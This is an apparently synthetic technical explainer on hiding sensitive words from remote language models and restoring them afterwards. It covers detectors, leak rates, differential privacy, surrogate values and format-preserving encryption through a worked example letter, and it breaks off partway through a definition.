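# Hiding sensitive words from a language model and restoring them afterwards: methods and leakage risks

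## How text is privatised before a language model reads it

Text privatisation, or prompt sanitisation, means hiding the sensitive words in a text before sending it to a large language model that someone else runs. A language model is a program that answers or continues text, and the text it receives is the prompt. Usually, software on the user's machine replaces names, figures and other revealing details, the remote model processes the altered text, and the user's machine restores the originals in the answer. People do this to use a model they cannot run themselves without showing its operator the private parts of their letters or company files.

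### What happens to a prompt after it arrives

The company running a remote model (the provider) can read everything a user sends. Network encryption ends at the provider's servers because an ordinary model computes on readable text. How long the text stays there depends on the product and the contract. OpenAI keeps API prompts and answers in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or the company judges it necessary to prevent harm. OpenAI does not train on this data unless the customer opts in. Customers can apply to OpenAI for zero retention, but some features store data even if it approves the request. Anthropic keeps prompts to its most capable models for at least 30 days and offered no zero-retention option when it launched them. It has since announced that business customers will be able to hold the retained monitoring data in cloud storage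 they control, in phases starting in fall 2026.

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of six American developers of consumer chatbots and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Some kept the chats indefinitely.

Stored text can leak. A security researcher accessed 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of an app called Chat & Ask AI, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. The app passes text on to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the flaw was in the app's own database, so careful storage by those three companies would not have prevented the leak. ChatGPT also once leaked chat histories through a flaw in an open-source library, as Edemacu and Wu describe in *Privacy Preserving Prompt Engineering* (2024).

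Courts and police can also demand it. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for content, meaning text or files users put into its services or got out of them, and disclosed data in 62 of those cases. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 such requests for the first half of 2026. Private litigants can serve civil subpoenas on OpenAI, which publishes instructions for doing so (OpenAI, 2026). In January 2026, a federal court in New York upheld an order that OpenAI hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs in a copyright case. The company keeps tens of billions of logs, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). On December 3, 2026, a California judge ordered most of one user's chat logs made public in a set of negligence suits. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*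 (2026) reports that, in the judge's view, OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, the American statute against disclosing users' electronic communications, covers ChatGPT. Other courts may disagree with this trial court's view, which came in an extreme case, but users can't be sure the statute will protect their chats.

A prompt can be exposed even if the model memorises nothing. Memorisation, in which a model repeats fragments of its training data to strangers, is the better-known privacy problem. *Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two risks by who the attacker is. Anyone with access to the model can try to extract training data, whereas the threat to a prompt comes mainly from the organisation hosting the model. Protections that act during training therefore do not protect prompts. However, if a provider trains on its users' chats,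 a prompt can become training data and be exposed to both risks.

### One letter, there and back

Suppose that Marta Lindqvist, an invented person, wants help with the following:

> My name is Marta Lindqvist. I am 46 and earn £38,400 a year as the only crane inspector at Corran Shipyard. I have multiple sclerosis, and my neurologist wants me off night shifts. Write to my manager asking for day work, and tell me what I would earn if my pay fell by a tenth.

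A program on her machine first detects the sensitive spans, the words or runs of words to hide. Say it finds five. It replaces each with a placeholder, an obvious stand-in that states the type of the hidden value, and records the pairs in a mapping table:

| Placeholder | Original value |
|---|---|
| [PERSON_1] | Marta Lindqvist |
| [AGE_1] | 46 |
| [SALARY_1] | £38,400 |
| [EMPLOYER_1] | Corran Shipyard |
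| [ILLNESS_1] | multiple sclerosis |

The program could instead have used surrogates, which are realistic but false values, so that Marta became "Anna Berg". With placeholders, the sanitised text that leaves her machine is this:

> My name is [PERSON_1]. I am [AGE_1] and earn [SALARY_1] a year as the only crane inspector at [EMPLOYER_1]. I have [ILLNESS_1], and my neurologist wants me off night shifts. Write to my manager asking for day work, and tell me what I would earn if my pay fell by a tenth.

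The remote model drafts a letter from [PERSON_1] that mentions [ILLNESS_1], and adds that the reduced pay would be nine tenths of [SALARY_1]. In the last step, called restoration, Marta's machine looks up each placeholder in the mapping table and replaces it with the original value. The restored letter is correct, but the answer about pay reads "nine tenths of £38,400", so Marta has to work out £34,560 herself.

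That arithmetic is a loss of utility, which is how well the final answer serves the user compared with the answer to the original text. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues define it by comparing the expected quality score of the model's answer to the original prompt with that of the restored answer to the sanitised prompt. They define it for each prompt separately because the loss varies so much. The placeholders would have made almost no difference if Marta had asked only for the letter, but they would have left the model with no basis for an answer if she had asked whether her salary was fair for her age.

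Casper, a browser extension that *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) describes and tests, follows the same steps. It finds personal details with rules and small local models, replaces them with dummy values before sending the text, and restores the originals from a local table when the answer returns.

### Who sees what

The trust boundary separates the machines that Marta trusts with her original letter from those she does not. Her laptop, the detector and the mapping table are inside it, and the provider is outside. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) also places the company that rents servers to the provider outside the boundary.

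Most research assumes an "honest but curious" provider, which runs the model as promised and does not tamper with the answers, but reads whatever reaches it. In *PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026), this provider sees the sanitised prompt, the model's raw answer and the published description of the sanitising method, but not the original prompt, the mapping table, the detector's scores or the user's decisions about what to restore. *Ask Without Telling* (2026) adds that the provider may store a whole exchange and analyse its messages together, so a detail that is harmless in Marta's first message may become harmful by her fifth.

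Replacement also leaves a good deal of information outside the text untouched. *LLM-Redactor* does not hide when a request was sent, how many were sent or which model the user chose, and it acknowledges in its threat model that deleting an employer's name achieves little if the employer pays the bill. Similarly, if Marta has a paid account, the provider already has her name on file, so replacing it with [PERSON_1] does little to hide who is writing. The placeholder is more useful when the letter concerns someone else, such as a patient or client, or when the text is later shared without the account record.

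Someone who later obtains the logs, by theft or court order, sees the stored prompts and answers, usually with dates and perhaps with account details. They cannot open the mapping table unless they also get hold of Marta's machine. Systems that copy prompts into search queries, tool calls or long-term memory give them more places to look.

Released text may also be read by outsiders, such as a researcher with a published collection of sanitised letters or an opposing lawyer with a court-ordered sample. Such a reader may have no account data but can have unlimited time and a lot of outside knowledge. Gu and colleagues exclude attackers who hold records about the particular user and attackers who break into the user's machine. The second exclusion is hard to avoid, because the procedure does not protect a machine that someone has broken into. The first is a more serious limitation, because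 a colleague at the shipyard who comes across the sanitised letter has the kind of knowledge it rules out.

### What the remaining words give away

That colleague would not need Marta's name to identify her. A direct identifier, such as a name or card number, points to one person or account by itself. Marta's age, job and employer are quasi-identifiers, which single someone out only in combination. Thousands of people are 46 and many work in shipyards, but Corran Shipyard has only one crane inspector. The program hid the shipyard's name and left her job visible, so a stranger learns little, but anyone who can guess the shipyard from other hints can identify her.

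Her illness identifies hardly anyone, but it is the fact she would least like to see in a log. The program replaced the words "multiple sclerosis" but left "my neurologist wants me off night shifts", so a reader can still guess that she has a disorder of the nervous system. Guessing a fact about a person from text that does not state it is called attribute inference. The placeholder [ILLNESS_1] also reveals that the hidden words name an illness. Gu and colleagues avoid that leak by sending opaque labels and keeping the type of each hidden value on the user's machine, though the word "neurologist" would remain unless their system also marked it for removal.

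*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) concludes from such leftovers that sanitisation is "a misplaced sense of safety" that cannot withstand a motivated adversary. This is right in the sense that sanitisation offers no guarantee, because deleting listed words does not ensure that the remaining words are safe. How often an attacker succeeds has to be measured by experiment, and it depends heavily on the text and on what the attacker already knows.

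A reconstruction attack tries to recover the hidden words themselves, rather than a fact about the person. Papers use "reconstruction" in two opposite senses. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a method that randomly scrambles the characters of a prompt and then relies on a language model to "reconstruct" the common words, which helps the user. The same paper measures privacy by how rarely the model "reconstructs" sensitive terms. In Marta's case, restoration means that her own machine puts the words back using the mapping table, and it should succeed every time. An outsider who tries to recover the words from the sanitised text without the table is making a reconstruction attack, which should fail.

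### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the probability of any output of a randomised procedure can depend on the protected input. The limit holds against every attacker, whatever their skill or prior knowledge, whereas testing against one attacker gives no assurance about a cleverer one.

In the original, global form, a trusted curator holds everyone's records and adds noise to the statistics it publishes. A user who distrusts the provider has no such curator. In the local form, the user adds the noise before anything leaves the machine. Edemacu and Wu give the definition. A random procedure A satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any set O of possible outputs,

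Pr[A(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(x′) ∈ O].

ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose the provider thinks Marta is equally likely to have multiple sclerosis or epilepsy. By Bayes' rule, the noisy text can shift those even odds to at most e^ε to 1. With ε = 0.1, the provider's confidence in either illness can rise from 50 to about 52.5 per cent, and with ε = 1 to about 73 per cent. With ε = 10, it can reach 99.995 per cent, so the guarantee offers almost no protection.

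A simple mechanism called k-ary randomised response, which *Protecting User Prompts* applies to single characters, meets the definition exactly. Take a list of k = 10 illnesses. The procedure reports the true one with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 9) and each of the others with probability 1/(e^ε + 9). At ε = 2 that comes to about 45 per cent for the truth and 6 per cent for each alternative, a ratio of e² or 7.4. It also means that more often than not the remote model would write to Marta's manager about an illness she does not have. (A looser variant, metric differential privacy, lets the bound weaken as two inputs grow further apart, so that 46 becomes hard to tell from 47 but not from 80.)

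Privacy budgets add up across the words in a text. If Marta's machine adds independent noise to each of the five spans at ε = 2, the probability of the whole sanitised letter is the product of five probabilities, so the bounds on their ratios multiply. For two letters that differ in all five spans, the bound is e¹⁰, about 22,000. For two letters that differ only in the illness, it is still e². But several words often reveal the same secret. If changing the illness would also change "neurologist" and the name of a drug, the budgets of all those words count against that secret. Producing a second copy of the letter with fresh noise uses the same amount of budget again. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, who add noise only to numbers whose size matters to the answer, fix a total ε for each prompt and give each of its t noisy numbers ε/t. Marta's age and salary would each get half, and the figures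 in a letter with twenty of them would be much noisier.

Later processing cannot weaken the guarantee as long as it does not use the original text. The output probabilities of any computation on the noisy text alone obey the same bound, because the computation has no other source of information about the input. The provider's model can therefore correct the grammar of a noisy letter without reducing privacy, and an attacker who runs any program on the letter is held to the same limit. The guarantee does not extend to the restored answer, which has to stay inside the trust boundary because restoration uses the original values. It also does not cover a program that uses the real letter to smooth the noisy text. The bound applies only to words that received noise, so if the procedure skips "neurologist", that word crosses the trust boundary unprotected.

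### The alternatives to replacement

Other methods hide the entire prompt. Encrypted computation lets the provider run the model on text it cannot read, but it is very slow. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recent system takes about 8 minutes to produce a single token (a word or piece of a word) with a model of 7 billion parameters. Secure hardware, which seals the computation off from the machine's owner, is far quicker. Lin and colleagues cite a throughput loss of under 20 per cent, but the method needs chips that many existing data centres lack. A model on the user's own machine sends nothing out, but it is usually weaker than the remote one, and prompts can still leak if the machine is shared. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) found that prompt information from 11 of 12 previous users was still recoverable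 after the system had wiped the model's working memory. People accept the gaps in replacement because it needs no special chips or cooperation from the provider and works with the best remote models as they are.

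## Finding the words to hide

The detector is the program that marks sensitive spans, and any span it misses reaches the provider in plain text. Recall is the share of sensitive values that it finds, and precision is the share of its markings that really are sensitive. Many papers combine precision P and recall R into F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which treats both kinds of error alike. Most users would consider a missed diagnosis worse than a false alarm, because the diagnosis ends up in the provider's logs, while a false alarm only slightly degrades the answer.

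### Patterns and checksums

The simplest detector is a list of patterns. Sixteen digits in a row are probably a card number, and an @ sign usually sits inside an email address. Many official numbers also contain a check digit, which lets a program test whether a candidate is valid. Jathanna (2026), in *SurrogateShield*, applies such a test to American bank routing numbers, whose nine digits d₀ to d₈ must satisfy

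3d₀ + 7d₁ + d₂ + 3d₃ + 7d₄ + d₅ + 3d₆ + 7d₇ + d₈ ≡ 0 (mod 10).

The number 123456780 passes because its sum is 150, a multiple of 10, and 123456781 fails. About one in ten random nine-digit numbers passes, so the test removes most false alarms from other numbers, such as order numbers.

The same check can make a program miss a card number. If Marta mistypes one digit, the number fails the check and a strict program leaves it unhidden, even though fifteen of its sixteen digits are correct. Patterns also tend to miss numbers written out in words, and they are nearly useless for finding names. In Jathanna's test, patterns alone would have missed at least one value in 68 per cent of 1,060 queries.

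### Named-entity recognisers

A named-entity recogniser is a model trained on labelled text to mark the names of people, places and organisations, using their spelling and the words around them. spaCy is a widely used free recogniser. Presidio, an open-source tool that began at Microsoft, combines spaCy with patterns. When Jathanna added spaCy to the patterns, F1 rose from 65 to 97 per cent. The 97 per cent is probably too high, since a language model wrote the test queries and Jathanna tuned the system's thresholds on them.

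Sensitive words are harder to find in untidy writing. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, filled templates with invented personal details to make 100 clean examples and 560 messy ones, with typos, abbreviations, mixed languages or no punctuation. On the messy text, spaCy still found 95 per cent of personal names, but its recall for places fell from 73 to 46 per cent. Presidio had the same figures for names and places because it relies on spaCy for both, while its patterns found every social security number. The templates used invented towns such as "Salaston", so recall for real places would probably be higher. But the scoring counted a value as found if the tool marked any part of it, so the tools would hide less in practice than their recall suggests.

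Recognisers also mark names that reveal nothing about the user. "Wyoming" is personal in "Revanth lives in Wyoming" but not in a question about the state's tax benefits. Jathanna's program does not hide a place name if it occurs only in clauses that begin with phrases such as "what is" or "tell me". This rule is a guess about the writer and can be wrong, because people also ask about the places where they live.

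### Trained span classifiers

A span classifier learns from text with private details labelled, then predicts whether each token is part of such a detail. In April, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a free classifier small enough to run on a laptop. It recognises eight types of private detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

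Privacy Filter depends heavily on nearby clues. In OpenAI's own tests, it found 92 per cent of phone numbers when a phrase such as "this is my home landline number" came just before the number, 57 per cent when the phrase came after, and 32 per cent when there was no phrase. Recall also falls as the distance between the clue and the number grows, for example when a user writes that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number but gives the number much later.

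*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tests the classifier on 32 benchmarks. Its F1 was 0.86 on AI4Privacy, a collection of synthetic documents with labelled personal details, but only 0.46 on synthetic medical consultations. Most of the drop was in precision, since recall barely changed (0.85 against 0.82). OpenAI points out that the medical collection labels only details about the person asking, so a detector loses precision when it correctly marks anyone else's name. The result on financial text is more worrying, with a recall of 0.49, because Privacy Filter caught formatted account numbers but missed employers and descriptions of benefits, the kind of detail that would identify Marta.

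Uppala also reports F1 below 0.04 for personal names in Ukrainian and Farsi, whereas OpenAI measured recall of 0.89 in Russian and 0.86 in Arabic on its own synthetic examples. Uppala's names come from encyclopaedic and news text, where many belong to public figures, but OpenAI trained Privacy Filter to mark private people. The model therefore probably handles these languages better than Uppala's scores suggest, though OpenAI itself warns of weaker results in non-Latin scripts.

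Classifiers can also do badly on data unlike their training data. *PIIBench* (2026) merges ten collections into one test. A classifier trained on AI4Privacy data scored an F1 of 0.05 on it, and Presidio, the best of the existing tools, scored 0.14. A detection counts as correct only if it has the exact boundaries and the right type, so these scores understate how much text the tools would hide. Still, they give little reason to expect the high scores that detectors earn on familiar data to carry over to other data.

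### Language models that judge context

A general language model can list the private details in a text without special training. *REDACT* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 caught 74 per cent of the most sensitive items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 77 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for Presidio. However, both models are remote, so using either to find what to hide means sending it the original text. The user needs a model inside the trust boundary, which is usually smaller.

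Zafar and Nowaczyk tested such a model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. It had the best F1 on the messy text, 0.85, but missed 22 per cent of personal names. For 14 of the 560 messages, its output was too malformed for the program to read, and a system without a fallback would have sent those messages unprotected. The model also labelled nearly half of the card numbers as social security numbers. These count as misses in the scoring, although redaction would still hide the numbers under the wrong label.

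Gu and colleagues look for sensitive context by masking one span at a time. A local estimator G(a | q) scores how strongly a prompt q points to a private attribute a, such as an illness. The contextual score of span i is

Cᵢ = maxₐ [G(a | q) − G(a | q∖i)]₊,

where q∖i is the prompt with that span masked and the plus sign turns negative values into zero. The span's final score is the larger of Cᵢ and a score from ordinary pattern matching. If Marta had mentioned only her neurologist, masking that word would remove most of the evidence for her illness, and the method would mark a word that appears on no list. In her actual letter "multiple sclerosis" stays visible while the program masks "neurologist", so the evidence hardly changes and "neurologist" may score close to zero. Scoring the text again after hiding the illness would probably catch it, but the published method scores each span once,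 against the original prompt.

### Why 99 per cent recall is not enough

Recall is measured per value, but a user sends whole documents, and one missed name can be enough to identify someone. If a document holds n sensitive values and the detector finds each with probability r, independently of the others, it finds all of them with probability rⁿ, so at least one leaks with probability 1 − rⁿ.

| Values in the document | Leaks at 95% recall | Leaks at 99% recall | Leaks at 99.9% recall |
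|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 26 | 74% | 23% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 9.5% |

If misses were independent, a detector would need a recall of 0.98^(1/26), or about 99.92 per cent, to keep leaks under 2 per cent in documents with 26 sensitive values each. But misses are not independent, since a detector that misses one value on a badly scanned page will miss others on it. At 99 per cent recall, the share of these documents that leak could be as low as 1 per cent, if the detector missed every value in a few documents and none in the rest, or as high as 26 per cent, if it never missed two values in the same document.

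### A test on whole documents

*Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tests how well tools find sensitive values in Russian and UK English documents, which average about 30 and 26 such values respectively. A program generated the documents, which include contracts, business letters and medical discharge summaries, and added typos and odd number formats to about 40 per cent of them. The benchmark covers five open tools, a list of patterns with checksums, and Beskorovainyi's own engine, pii-roundtrip, which adds rules to two of the open tools.

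The detection thresholds were recall of at least 99 per cent for structured identifiers and 95 per cent for names, addresses and organisations, with leaks in at most 2 per cent of documents. Before running any tool on the final 1,000 documents per language, Beskorovainyi published the files, the decision rules and a promise to report the result whatever it was. A "no home dataset" rule also bars judging a tool on data its own authors released. The rule matters for GLiNER Guard, a classifier that found 87 per cent of structured identifiers in its authors' Russian dataset but 71 per cent in someone else's.

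The table gives the share of final documents in which each tool left a whole value, or any part of one, visible.

| Tool | Whole value, Russian | Whole value, UK | Any part, Russian | Any part, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pii-guard (Russian only) | 60.8% | – | 99.9% | – |
| GLiNER Guard Omni | 99.6% | 58.3% | 99.9% | 83.5% |
| Presidio | 87.1% | 61.1% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 97.0% | 81.1% | 99.6% | 96.8% |
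| Prompt Anonymizer (English only) | – | 100% | – | 100% |
| Patterns with checksums | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| pii-roundtrip | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The best existing tools leaked much less often on outside texts, in 0.7 per cent of Russian and 4.0 per cent of UK ones, but those texts hold fewer than three sensitive values each on average. The difference is due partly to the larger number of values per document and partly to noise. Even without noise, pii-guard leaked in 41 per cent of Russian documents and GLiNER Guard in 38 per cent of UK ones.

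The formula can also be checked against GLiNER Guard's results on the UK documents, which hold an average of 12.6 identifiers and 13.2 names, addresses and organisations each. GLiNER Guard fully masked 95.4 per cent of the identifiers and 88.9 per cent of the other values. If misses were independent, at least part of a value would remain visible in 1 − 0.954^12.6 × 0.889^13.2, or 88 per cent, of documents. This is fairly close to the observed 83.5 per cent.

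The result for pii-roundtrip needs more caution. Beskorovainyi developed the engine over six earlier sets of documents from the same generator, so the final test closely resembles the data used to develop it. The generator and the engine also share their checksum code, and Beskorovainyi calls the identifier results "close to circular". The existing tools ran with their documented defaults and were not tuned to these documents. On the outside UK texts, the engine leaked in 0.9 per cent and GLiNER Guard in 4.0 per cent, a difference of about four times rather than almost 300. Even that comparison favours the engine, because the same generator had inserted 83 per cent of the identifiers. Beskorovainyi tested no real documents, and the engine missed its separate threshold for restoring Russian names. The benchmark is stronger evidence that existing tools leak in long documents than that the new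 engine would avoid such leaks.

### The cost of hiding too much

A detector could reach perfect recall by marking every word, so a detection result is complete only if it also measures over-redaction, the removal of harmless text.

*BodhiPromptShield* measures the share of exact identifiers still readable after masking ("exposed") and the share of non-sensitive text that survives ("kept"). It measures both on 300 AI4Privacy documents and on 493 records of agent tasks from PrivacyLens, a benchmark of how AI agents handle private information.

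| Detector | AI4Privacy: exposed | AI4Privacy: kept | PrivacyLens: exposed | PrivacyLens: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 52.2% | 97% | 8.9% | 93% |
| Imitation of Casper | 46.7% | 95% | 1.4% | 91% |
| Learned detector | 7.4% | 80% | 1.8% | 75% |
| Hand-written rules | 56.3% | 70% | 11.2% | 60% |

The learned detector's large lead on AI4Privacy shrinks on PrivacyLens, where most identifiers are ordinary names and email addresses. The imitation of Casper does slightly better there and keeps far more text. The learned detector is a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, trained on AI4Privacy's own training documents. Its precision on that collection was 0.36, so nearly two thirds of its markings were false alarms. When *BodhiPromptShield* trained the same detector on clinical notes instead, the detector left 75.4 per cent of AI4Privacy's identifiers exposed. The hand-written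 rules deleted more harmless text than any other method in the table but still exposed more identifiers than Presidio, so over-redaction does not always improve privacy.

### Setting up a detector

Altered spelling or formatting defeats some detectors. A look-alike letter from another alphabet or an invisible character can stop a pattern from matching, whether someone added it deliberately or it came with text copied from a PDF. *BodhiPromptShield* suggests normalising the text first (converting it to standard characters and removing invisible ones) as the remedy that takes the least effort, but did not test this. Normalising does not help with numbers written in words, for which pii-roundtrip has a separate rule.

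Most detectors give each span a confidence score and hide the spans that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold normally raises recall but adds false alarms, so detectors can be compared fairly only at the same false-alarm rate. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) therefore sets each detector to a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, before comparing recall. A lower threshold does not always help. *BodhiPromptShield* tested seven thresholds from 0.30 to 0.80 on 256 constructed prompts, and exposure was 12.5 per cent at every one because the detector scored almost every word either very low or very high. The only way to know whether a lower threshold will help is to try several on a labelled sample of the text one intends to send.

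The types of information a detector covers can matter more than its threshold. Of the five spans in Marta's letter, Privacy Filter's eight types cover only her name, so her age, salary, employer and illness would go through even if the classifier worked perfectly. OpenAI says that changing the types requires further training. In Beskorovainyi's test, pii-guard's leak rate is 60.8 per cent, or 31.5 per cent excluding the types it does not support. Those include organisations, so the lower figure does not apply to a user who needs to hide their employer. Combinations of details can also identify a person. Jathanna's program warns the user about ten of them, including postcode, date of birth and gender. The privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney estimated that these three together single out 87 per cent of Americans.

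Once a program finds a sensitive value, it should hide every mention of it. GLiNER Guard sometimes masked a full name in the body of a document but left it in the signature, or missed a short form such as a title and surname. pii-roundtrip searches the whole document again for each name and organisation it has found, including the different case endings of Russian names. It also searches for them in later messages of the same session. Matching too loosely can merge different people. An early version of pii-roundtrip gave people with the same surname one placeholder, which turned a landlord and a tenant into a single party. Beskorovainyi considers this worse than a leak because the user is unlikely to notice it. The current version gives an ambiguous mention its own placeholder.

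## Replacing words with placeholders, invented values or ciphertext

The choice of replacement for the marked words determines how much the remote model can still do with the text. The table shows two sentences from Marta's letter after four kinds of replacement. A fifth kind, encryption, suits card and account numbers, which her letter does not contain.

| Replacement | What the provider receives |
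|---|---|
| Deletion | I am ___ and earn ___ a year as the only crane inspector at ___. I have ___. |
| Typed placeholders | I am [AGE_1] and earn [SALARY_1] a year as the only crane inspector at [EMPLOYER_1]. I have [ILLNESS_1]. |
| Surrogates | I am 43 and earn £36,900 a year as the only crane inspector at Tarve Docks. I have epilepsy. |
| Generalisation | I am in my forties and earn £35,000 to £40,000 a year as an inspector at a shipyard. I have a long-term neurological condition. |

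### Deletion and placeholders

Deleting sensitive words reveals the least to the provider, but it also leaves the model with the least information. If Marta had named both her manager and her neurologist, the model would receive two identical blanks and could not distinguish who wanted what. Numbered placeholders such as [PERSON_2] and [PERSON_3] solve this by keeping the two people distinct throughout the letter, but they also reveal each hidden value's type and where it recurs.

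Deleting a sensitive value or replacing it with a placeholder doesn't work if the model has to use the value. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give the example of a request for all bank accounts with a balance above $2,000. If the program deletes the balances or replaces them with placeholders such as [BALANCE_1], the model has no numbers to compare with $2,000.

### Surrogates

Replacing a sensitive word with an invented value, or surrogate, keeps the sentence natural. Jathanna's program, SurrogateShield, draws its surrogates from Faker, a free library that generates false names, addresses and numbers. SurrogateShield tracks the surrogates used in a session so that two people never share one, and it gives false card numbers correct check digits. Faker tends to produce common Western names and American addresses, so its values can look out of place in a letter about a British shipyard.

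SurrogateShield changes some addresses only slightly. If a user asks which pharmacies are open near their home, a false city would make the answer useless, so the program only changes the house number, by two to eight. The provider still learns the street. If the message mentions a sensitive topic, such as HIV or domestic violence, the program replaces the whole address.

Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll (2026), in *Veil-Then-Reveal*, choose false names with a secret key. They use a keyed hash (HMAC), which turns a text and a key into a number that looks random to anyone without the key. The position of the false name in a list P is

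i = HMAC(K, b ‖ r ‖ v) mod |P|,

where v is the real name in lower case, b is its category and K is a key that changes with every session. If another person already has the name at position i, the program raises the counter r by one and tries again. Marta therefore keeps one false name throughout a session and almost certainly gets a different one in the next, so the provider cannot use it to link the two. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so the program also needs a mapping table.

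The method tries to match the gender of the real name, but this can fail. In one test record, the given name Richmond was in neither the male nor the female list, and the program chose "Samantha Leonard". The model wrote "contact her", and "her" remained after the program restored the real name.

Invented facts do more damage than invented names. If the program changes Marta's multiple sclerosis to epilepsy, the model may write that night shifts are dangerous because lost sleep can trigger seizures. Restoration changes the illness back but leaves that argument in the letter, so her manager reads a reason that does not apply to her. When the program used placeholders, Marta could see that the answer was incomplete. With a false salary of £36,900, the model calculates her reduced pay as £33,210. The mapping table does not contain that figure, so restoration leaves it unchanged, and Marta does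 not learn that the correct amount is £34,560.

Elmahallawy and colleagues give a similar example from a collection of requests. A user asked which master's programmes at CMU, Columbia and JHU would best prepare them to become a technical leader at Boeing. The program replaced all four names with invented company names such as "Dawson-Hale". The restored answer recommends one programme at CMU and one at Columbia, although the model received neither name and could base its choice only on the course titles.

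Surrogates have a privacy advantage because a reader cannot easily tell which words are false. Jathanna asked Claude Haiku to recover 196 hidden values from 100 queries. It recovered three from the versions with placeholders, two of them places, and none from the versions with surrogates. This is weak evidence, because if both methods were equally safe, all three recoveries would still come from the same method one time in four. Jathanna argues correctly that no model can infer the original value from a randomly generated substitute alone, but the surrounding words can still point to the original, as "neurologist" does in Marta's letter.

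### Generalisation

Generalisation replaces a value with a broader description that is still true, as when "a man aged 53" becomes "a man in his fifties". The model can then give Marta a true answer about her pay. If her pay is given as £35,000 to £40,000, nine tenths of it is £31,500 to £36,000, a range that contains the right figure.

It is hard to know how broad the description has to be. In *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, Grötzner and Tippe require k(p′) ≥ 5, where k(p′) is the number of real people or organisations that fit the description in the rewritten prompt p′. Among the versions that meet this condition, they look for the one that minimises Δ(p, p′), the change in meaning from the original prompt p. Nobody can count everyone who fits a description, so a language model estimates k from its general knowledge.

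The model first removes sensitive details that the request does not need. It then replaces names and confidential data with consistent invented values, so that "Project Titan" becomes "Project Atlas", and broadens other identifying details, so that "University of Oxford" becomes "a leading UK university". It deletes a detail only if fewer than five candidates would otherwise remain. Finally, it checks the whole text again for revealing combinations of details.

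In Marta's letter, "an inspector at a shipyard" would be broad enough. Her illness could stay in the text, because Grötzner and Tippe try to break the link between a fact and a person and accept that the fact remains visible. That may be enough for a letter published without account data, but it does not help against a provider that has her name on file.

On 127 test prompts, Grötzner and Tippe's method neutralised 90 per cent of the risks from trade secrets, compared with less than 5 per cent for Presidio. Presidio is a weak baseline because it looks for names and identifiers rather than trade secrets. A more serious problem is that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a remote model, did the rewriting. Grötzner and Tippe used it to simulate a future local model because the three small models they tried on a consumer graphics card could not reliably detect implied details, such as those about health. They also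 found that some technical questions cannot be both private and useful, because the answer depends on the information that needs hiding, such as a proprietary error code.

A weaker model may generalise sensitive text badly. When *BodhiPromptShield* used a model with 8 billion parameters to write the generalised text, 12.9 per cent of exact identifiers still reached the agent's final action, compared with 13.7 per cent without protection.

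### Format-preserving encryption

Ordinary encryption turns a card number into a random-looking string that a model may not recognise as a card number. Format-preserving encryption turns a 16-digit card number into another 16-digit number. The secret key assigns each of the 10¹⁶ possible numbers a unique replacement, and anyone who holds the key can recover the original. If Marta added her eight-digit bank account number, 20731146, the provider might see 58190362.

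Card numbers encrypted this way have the right length, but only about one in ten has a correct check digit. Elmahallawy and colleagues measured 8.5 per cent for their own scheme. A wrong check digit does not matter if the model only copies the number, but a payment form would reject the number. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues point out that designers can add a correct check digit as a constraint on the encryption.

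Dates need more care, because only 73,049 of the 100 million eight-digit strings are dates between 1900 and 2099. Elmahallawy and colleagues number the valid dates from 0 to 73,048 and encrypt the number. They encrypt any result above 73,048 again until it falls within the range, then convert it back into a date. This takes about 1.4 rounds of encryption on average. In their test, 88.4 per cent of the encrypted dates were valid, compared with 0.3 per cent for the digit-by-digit encryption in Preempt, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' system.

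Encrypting each date separately also destroys the order of the dates. One prompt described an article written in August 2014 and updated in January 2017. After encryption, the update came 72 years before the article. For such texts, Elmahallawy and colleagues shift every date, including the one given as today's, by the same secret number of days, up to 4,000 in either direction. They exclude shifts of whole weeks, which would preserve weekdays, and of nearly whole years, which would preserve seasons. In 97 conversations with two dates each, the shift always preserved their order, while separate encryption did so in 54 per cent. However, the intervals between dates remain visible, and anyone who knows one true date can work out the others.

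Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also encrypt names. They list 1,000 first names and 1,000 surnames, so that each full name corresponds to a six-digit number. They encrypt this number and convert the result back into a name. The method needs a long list, and they conclude that the roughly 195 countries are too few for format-preserving encryption.

Preempt gives each user one permanent key, so it can decrypt an old answer without having stored a mapping table. However, the same card number always becomes the same false number, which lets the provider recognise it across sessions. *Veil-Then-Reveal* prevents this by using session keys.

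### What Preempt guarantees

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues define a prompt sanitiser as four procedures:

1. Setup generates a secret key K.
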